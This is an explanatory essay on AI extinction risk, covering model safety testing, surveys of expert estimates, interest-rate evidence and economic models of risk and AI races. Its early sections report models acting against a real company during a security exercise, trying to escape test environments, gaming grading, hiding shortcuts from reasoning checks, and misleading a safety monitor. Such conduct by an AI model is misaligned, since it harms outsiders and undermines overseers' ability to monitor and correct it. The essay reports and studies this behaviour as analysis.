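The model's judgement got worse as the incident went on. Anthropic replayed the incident, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the software, it did so in almost none.

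Anthropic also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet. A model that cared about strangers would presumably have been more careful once it suspected the target was real.

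Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless browsing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. This looks more like obedience than concern for the company, although the extra evidence added little to what the model had already identified.

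An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from that point. In another test, Anthropic told the model that it could give up without penalty if it had a good reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. The model may have been reluctant to attack strangers, but it may also have been mainly trying to avoid a bad grade.

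Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what they had done or had any goal beyond completing the task. This is reassuring about the plots pessimists fear most. But a much stronger AI could do enormous damage without a secret goal if it were as careless about strangers as Mythos 5.

### Signs of improvement

Anthropic simulated these situations and tested several generations of Claude in them. The table lists the models in rough order of release.

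| Model | Runs with severely harmful actions in a security exercise | Runs with attempts to escape the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The last two models did far better than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of the six, so models don't necessarily behave worse as they become more capable. But in the security exercise, both newer models did slightly worse than Opus 4.6. They did serious harm only after stating that the situation was fake. It was indeed fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what these results mean for the real world.

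Differences in training probably explain part of the pattern. Anthropic had developed tasks that a model could not complete honestly and that rewarded it for admitting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. When it later trained a half-finished Mythos 5 with more of these tasks, the model's score on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to an average of 2.8. The released model scored 4.1.

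Training can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its reasoning alone would have overstated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

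Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon tempting opportunities to sabotage the systems that monitor it, and the model didn't take them. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading.

### Why good behaviour is ambiguous

Developers learn little from a test that almost any model would pass. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to care about people or to care only about its grade. A caring model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a grade-seeker that recognises the test passes 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it cares rises from 50% to 51%. If the grade-seeker didn't recognise the test and passed only half the time, the same result would raise the chance to 66%.

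Models behave well in an enormous number of ordinary conversations, which is good evidence about how the next model will treat its users but much weaker evidence about how an AI would act if nobody could correct it. Optimists can point out that most of these conversations don't look like tests, and that a model that was only pretending would probably slip now and then. But a grade-seeker has little to gain by mistreating someone who wants help with a letter, and no ordinary conversation offers a chance to take over the world.

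Reading a model's reasoning helps, but it doesn't settle the question. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 by offering them a choice between their grader and someone else. The models mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted in its favour in 39% to 42%. The reasoning can also mislead readers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was getting hurt. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

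### Testing for concern

Højmark's method distinguishes a model that wants good grades from one that follows its developers, but neither motive is the same as caring about people. An obedient model might harm strangers if its developers allowed it, and a caring model might sometimes disobey. Researchers could extend the method by teaching copies of a model different combinations of beliefs about whether the grader rewards an action, whether the developers permit it, and whether it hurts someone outside the company.

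For example, a model that schedules hospital appointments could finish faster by dropping patients who are hard to reach. The table lists what three kinds of model would do if they cared only about finishing faster.

| What the copy believes about dropping patients | Grade-seeking model | Obedient model | Caring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, permitted, harmful | Drops them | May drop them | Keeps them |
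| Rewarded, forbidden, harmless | Drops them | Keeps them | May drop them |
| Penalised, permitted, harmless | Keeps them | May drop them | May drop them |

The first row matters most because only concern for the patients gives the model a reason to keep them. Real models will probably have a mixture of motives, so researchers would need to measure how much each belief changes the model's behaviour. If the model dropped patients 60 percentage points less often when it believed they would suffer, and only 5 points more often when it believed the grader rewarded dropping them, concern for the patients would be its main motive.

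A model might still suspect that a hidden grader rewards kindness, so researchers could tell some copies that training has ended and that nobody will check this part of their work. They could also raise the reward for harming patients to see how much the model would give up to protect them. Repeating the experiment with each new generation would show whether concern grows or shrinks as models become more capable. That trend is closer to what Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about than any single result.

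Such experiments can't include a real chance to take over. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would act on it, so researchers have good reason to start with current models.

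## How likely people think extinction is

Nobody can work out the chance of extinction from tests on today's models, so researchers ask people to estimate it. Median estimates in the best-known surveys range from below 1% to 25%. Much of that spread exists because researchers asked about different events.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May and June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
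| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers in a larger survey | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causes extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people are left | 2100 | 3% |
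| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people whose past predictions, mostly about politics and economics, have been exceptionally accurate. The 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers, and rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for being right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

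| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

The slow column is probably already too low. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar slow scenario, in which AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI agents now often finish longer jobs. But the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, and those don't exist yet.

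The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next LEAP round, which was about benefits such as longer lives. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, ran another round in 2024. Replying to a question in July 2025, she said the results should be out soon (AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but they don't seem to have appeared. In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

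### Different disasters

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, could still leave more than 7 billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance to an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 3% chance to extinction, making extinction about a quarter as likely. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% chance of such a catastrophe under rapid progress would correspond to a 2.5% chance of extinction.

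LEAP's question also excludes some of the futures that alignment researchers fear, such as an AI takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive, or a gradual disempowerment in which people survive but lose their influence.

The 59 safety leaders answered a much broader question, which didn't mention AI, so their 25% is not an estimate of extinction. They also didn't all mean the same thing by that figure. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

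Some surveys cover outcomes far less severe than extinction. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged that the chance of catastrophic outcomes was above 10% if the world carried on as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

Respondents also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The median safety leader expected AGI by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median LEAP expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in one way, since it leaves out physical work. The panel may be too cautious, because it forecast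 that the best models would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the panel had finished answering. But later arrival can't explain the whole gap in risk estimates, because LEAP's 10% already assumes rapid progress by 2030.

### Economists as a group

No published survey seems to have asked economists as a group how likely extinction is. Karger and colleagues asked academic economists about growth, jobs, wealth and policy. LEAP includes economists, but its summary gives a single figure for all the experts. Economists who write about AI catastrophe, such as Robin Hanson, Charles Jones and Tyler Cowen, chose the subject, so their opinions can't represent the profession's.

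### Estimates by named people

In autumn 2026, several AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". On 23 October, Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put it at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Christiano's figures from the same autumn are for an AI takeover, so they aren't comparable with these.

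These four people are not a representative sample. Reporters have little reason to write about a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand, and many people have no figure to give. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he always worried more about climate change and doesn't know how much he should worry about AI, which is why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He adds that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

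### Who answers

Surveys of people who already care about AI risk tend to find high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard, before a talk on the subject, was between 40% and 60%, about twice that of the safety leaders. The question was adapted from the 2023 survey but added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent a disaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI progress to the public, gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of more than 10%.

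The 59 safety leaders came by invitation to an event about existential risk, and people who think the risk is tiny rarely become leaders in AI safety.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers did more to limit selection bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers wrote to every author they could reach from a set of leading publications, kept the topic out of the invitation, paid people to answer and sent many reminders. Even so, only about 15% took part. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If researchers with such views were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among all those invited would still be between 23% and 34%.

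### What the question suggests

In the 2022 round of the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from any AI cause was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people failing to control AI, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

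Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a veteran AI researcher, declined to take part in the 2023 survey and objected to its framing. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI, an open question that avoids suggesting extinction as an answer. It concludes that extinction isn't their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

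The public's answers vary even more. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), though "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. When polls ask for a probability, the median answer is about 15%. When they ask people to name threats in their own words, only about 7% of Americans mention AI, a figure that Rethink Priorities cites from another organisation's poll.

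Survey answers can also be misread because of how a question was worded. In 2025, LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Their answer, 23%, could be mistaken for the chance they gave rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate would have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction made after readers objected.

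### Very small probabilities

Most people have no feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, although the first is a hundred times as likely. In the 2022 tournament, 5% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were below about one in a million and 5% were above 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero. People who don't know what to say often choose a round number such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a median of 5% may partly reflect that habit.

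The mean can also differ a lot from the median. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same median and mean. Four of the five answers would be well below the mean, because the 65% answer raises it so much.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. They answered about 10%, and nearly all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. These answers add very little evidence, because the models learned from text that people wrote, including reports of these same surveys, and many learned from much the same text.

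### Interest rates

Investors have more reason than survey respondents to forecast carefully, because they lose money if they are wrong. Some economists have therefore looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, for signs that investors expect advanced AI.

Expecting extinction should raise interest rates. Suppose you would lend someone $100 for a year if they paid back $103. If you thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would be alive in a year, you would ask for about $114 instead. Otherwise you might as well spend the money now.

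Expecting explosive growth should also raise interest rates. If you are going to be ten times as rich in a decade, you have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. When most people want to borrow and few want to lend, rates rise until some people decide to borrow less or lend more.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish combined these two effects. In early 2023 they argued that long-term real interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting either kind of transformation within the next few decades. A standard formula for the real interest rate is

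r = ρ + γ × g + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, and h is the chance each year that everyone dies. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The table assumes that ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 | 3.07% |
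| 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 4.1% |
| 3.5% growth and no risk of extinction | 4.5% |
| 2% growth and a one in three chance of extinction within ten years | 7.1% |
| 18% growth and no risk of extinction | 19% |

Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect growth like that in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and fairly good evidence that they don't share Turner's odds. But we can't tell from low rates whether investors agree with the AI researchers of 2023, because a 5% chance of extinction spread over the century would raise rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A moderate rise would also be ambiguous, because the 3.5% growth that economists expect under rapid AI progress would raise rates slightly more than a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years would.

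Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied how American bonds moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. Using a simple economic model, Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as investors expecting less growth or thinking extreme outcomes less likely. Those outcomes include extinction and an economy in which almost nothing is scarce, so the fall in yields doesn't show which of them investors had in mind.

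Another possible explanation is that workers expect their wages to fall. In the models of full automation, wages can collapse while the economy booms, and a worker who expects this should save more, which pushes interest rates down. The formula leaves this out because it treats everyone as one average person whose spending rises with the economy. The study also covers only a limited number of releases, all of them before AI could do much of what it does now, and other news moves bond prices every day.

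### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has pressed people who worry about AI to put their case in forms that economists can test. In 2023 he asked Yudkowsky and others for a formal model of the risk, as *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* recounts. By September 2026 he was asking for a forecast that someone could invest in. His reasoning was that people who expect disaster should be able to name something whose price will rise or fall because of it.

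*Betting on AI risk* lists two common answers to an earlier version of this question. Some people worried about AI risk say they bought shares in the chip company Nvidia and got rich. Others say markets can't price an event nobody has seen before.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gives a version of the first answer. People worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia stock or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares. Some recommend options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises a great deal. They believe that AI will transform the world and that it might then kill everyone. The first belief matters far more to an investor, so people who fear AI and people who are enthusiastic about it should buy the same things. The investors who disagree with both groups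 are those who think AI is a bubble.

Yglesias didn't expect Cowen to be satisfied, and admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that the worried view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. But he also blamed the optimists for calling anyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wondering why such people don't act as if the world were doomed.

Yglesias is right about shares. If everyone dies, Nvidia and a chain of bakeries become equally worthless, so the fear of extinction gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. It does give people a reason to prefer money now to money later, and the usual way to get money now is to borrow it. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 for ten years at 5% interest. They will owe $1,629 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. With a one in three chance of extinction, they would repay $1,086 on average, which is like borrowing at 0.8% a year. With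 a 10% chance, it is like borrowing at 3.9%, which is a small advantage given the 90% chance of having to repay in full. Most people who accept Hubinger's figure would be foolish to run up debts, so having ordinary mortgages and pensions doesn't suggest that they are insincere.

People who fear extinction could give Cowen a more distinctive forecast if they expect other investors to adopt their view before any disaster. Growing fear of extinction should lower the prices of long-term bonds and shares together, because both pay out only if people are alive to be paid. If everyone came to accept a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, shares would lose a little under a tenth of their value. Growing optimism about AI should also lower bond prices, but raise the share prices of companies that stand to gain. Someone who expects the fear to spread could therefore bet on both bonds and shares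 falling. But stock markets often fall by a tenth for other reasons, and a jump in real interest rates unrelated to AI can lower both prices.

People could also bet on smaller disasters, since the winners would still be alive to be paid. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%. A bet on such a disaster would test whether the experts are too gloomy, although the disaster itself wouldn't prove that extinction was likely.

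Few traders have a reason to make that bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if the disaster has happened, and it sells for 35 cents because most buyers agree with the public. A trader who trusts the experts would expect to earn about 2.4% a year. If a safe bond pays 4%, the trader will buy the bond instead, and the contract's price will stay at 35 cents. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that someone will have to put money into such markets before traders come.

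## How much extinction risk economists would accept for growth

People who agree on the chance of extinction can still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI. We accept a small risk of death whenever we drive, because we think the trip is worth it. A few economists have asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for much faster growth. Their answers depend mostly on how much extra money is worth to people who are already well off, and on whether AI would also lengthen people's lives.

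Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) starts with the value that US policymakers put on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

### A simplified one-time choice

In a simplified version of Jones's question, people choose between keeping their present consumption forever and using an AI that will immediately either multiply it by 10 or kill everyone. The example sets present consumption at 1, the value of being dead at 0, and the value of a year of life now at 6.

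The value of a tenfold rise depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 6 + ln *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. People break even at the extinction risk *p* for which

(1 − *p*) × (6 + ln 10) = 6

This gives *p* = ln 10/(6 + ln 10), or about 28%.

If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. A year is worth 6 at present consumption and 6.9 at ten times as much, so the break-even risk for a tenfold rise is 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. A year is never worth more than 7, however rich people become, so they should never accept a risk above 1/7.

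| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even risk if γ is 1 | Break-even risk if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 14.3% |

If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, people would accept nearly certain extinction for a large enough fortune. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much work in economics uses a γ above 1.

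In his own first model, people choose how many years to run the AI. Each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. With γ at 1, they run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and face a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they run it for four and a half years, become 57% richer and face a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, they never start.

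### Why longer lives matter more

Jones's second model has a one-time risk and assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. The table lists the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
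| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption justifies only half as much risk as in the simplified example, because ordinary growth would have made people much richer anyway.

Halving the death rate matters far more than extra income. Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate raises the combined rate to 2%. At that rate, an endless stream of years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times one year. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67. People would accept a 25% chance of extinction for that gain, even if their income didn't rise. This is because a second century of life may be worth as much as the first, whereas more consumption adds little to the life of someone already rich.

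Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction at about 10%. In Jones's model with γ at 2, that risk is not worth taking for growth alone, but it is if AI also halves the death rate. Whether to accept the risk therefore depends on how much AI improves medicine and whether people could get the same improvements more safely.

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model and finds cases where pausing is best. In the simplified example, suppose γ is 2, the risk is 10%, and people discount future years at the same combined 2%. Using the AI now is slightly better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if research in the meantime cuts the risk below about 9.3%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, research has to cut the risk to about 4.5% to justify the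 wait, because many people would die before the new medicine arrived.

### What safety is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His baseline makes four further assumptions:

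- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about those already alive.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

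Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In the remaining third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the best amount would be zero.

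Nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys, so these percentages are much less certain than the value of a life. Jones allows for spending to be anywhere from useless to almost perfectly effective. But his result doesn't depend on believing that disaster is likely, and it fits with his earlier paper, because even a risk worth taking may be worth spending a great deal to reduce.

### Whether faster growth is safer

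Jones's first paper treats extinction risk as something society accepts in exchange for growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argue that faster growth can lower the total risk.

Suppose existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, give humanity a 0.5% chance of extinction each year until it develops good enough defences in 60 years. Its chance of surviving that period is about 74%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 30 years and the chance rises to 86%. If progress stops, the danger never ends and humanity eventually goes extinct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of living with existing technology "state risk".

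Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, as pollution often does when countries develop. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival, and jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

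According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the cause of the risk, when new technology is the more plausible cause. In the 2024 version, the risk comes from technology, and the model still produces the curve provided γ is above 1 and governments choose safety policies well.

The argument can fail in several ways, for example if dangerous technology speeds up but safety research doesn't. If AI reaches dangerous capabilities in half the time but alignment research takes as long as before, people will have dangerous systems without the defences.

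The danger may also come from introducing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk". Suppose the world gets through a series of risky experiments in half the time. If the yearly risk doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles. Stopping for good would avoid the later experiments.

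Governments may not do more for safety as their countries get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments choose the best policy, and acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their result.

The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may well be high. That is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for hurrying towards superintelligence, because a race would speed up one dangerous technology far more than its safeguards.

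Two papers from autumn 2026 apply the same distinction to AI. Both start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and both attribute half of the danger to state risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slower progress means more months with each dangerous system but also more time for safety research. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the systems are and how productive the research is.

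In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of AI's development. With these figures, a one-year pause at the halfway point would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 51%, before counting the danger of the pause itself. The pause would do more harm than good only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were above about 49%. This strongly supports pausing, but it depends on an assumed rate of progress in alignment.

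### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for introducing AI slowly because people learn over time whether it is dangerous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point can't go back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times what they produce.

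Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Industries where a disaster would do little damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the riskiest should wait.

Faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce it everywhere. If it improves by 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more quickly.

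Companies adopt AI too quickly in this model because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of AI according to the danger in each industry, or banning it from the most dangerous ones until it has proved fairly safe. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) doubt that taxes are enough, because developers disagree about the risks and regulators can't see what each developer believes. They would let regulators require a limited trial before deciding whether to allow public release.

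Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the extra years on a slow path as more exposure to danger, while Acemoglu and Lensman treat them as more time to learn. Learning from years without a disaster works well for harms such as disinformation, which people can notice and study, but badly for an AI takeover if a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win. In that case, twenty years without a disaster from weak systems would be little evidence of how the first strong one would behave. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that they simplify by assuming people learn equally fast however widely the technology is used.

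### Why competitors take more risk

All these calculations concern the best choice for society as a whole, but rival developers make the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to build AGI. Each can spend longer on safety research, but the first to deploy takes nearly all the gains. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same disaster.

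Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, costs 10 to deploy and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 2,000.

- A country that deploys first expects 90 − 200 − 10 = −120.
- A country whose rival deploys first expects −200.

Deploying first is better by 80, although it is a terrible gamble. If the loss from the disaster is 20,000 instead, the figures become −1,920 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 80. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because a country that waits suffers it too. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

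Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries race even though they expect a net loss. In this example, a country gains from deploying first once AGI is worth more than about 11, but the gamble has a positive expected value only above 233.

The race gets worse if each country thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose each believes its rival's AI has a 15% chance of causing the disaster. Waiting then looks worse by another 100, and fear of extinction gives both countries a stronger reason to hurry. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face the same dilemma.

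Tan's result holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might also hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. When the disaster would mean a loss of 2,000, waiting is better if the rival holds back with a probability above 40%. For a loss of 20,000, a probability above 4% is enough. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which countries choose before the race begins, and a bad enough disaster makes cooperation stable. An international agreement could therefore change the outcome even if neither country became less selfish, as long as each could see that the other was complying.

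Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's gains. In the example, if the loser received more than about 44% of the value of AGI, nobody would gain by deploying first. Liability might deter a developer that worries about smaller accidents, but it could not be enforced after extinction.

### Who counts and who agrees

In his calculations, Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, because if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

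Philosophers have long disagreed about how much those descendants matter. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh contrasts two positions. On a person-affecting view, extinction harms only people who exist, since nobody suffers from never being born. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. Leigh adds that future people can't vote, bargain or pay us to protect them. He also doubts that economists should discount lives as they discount money. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

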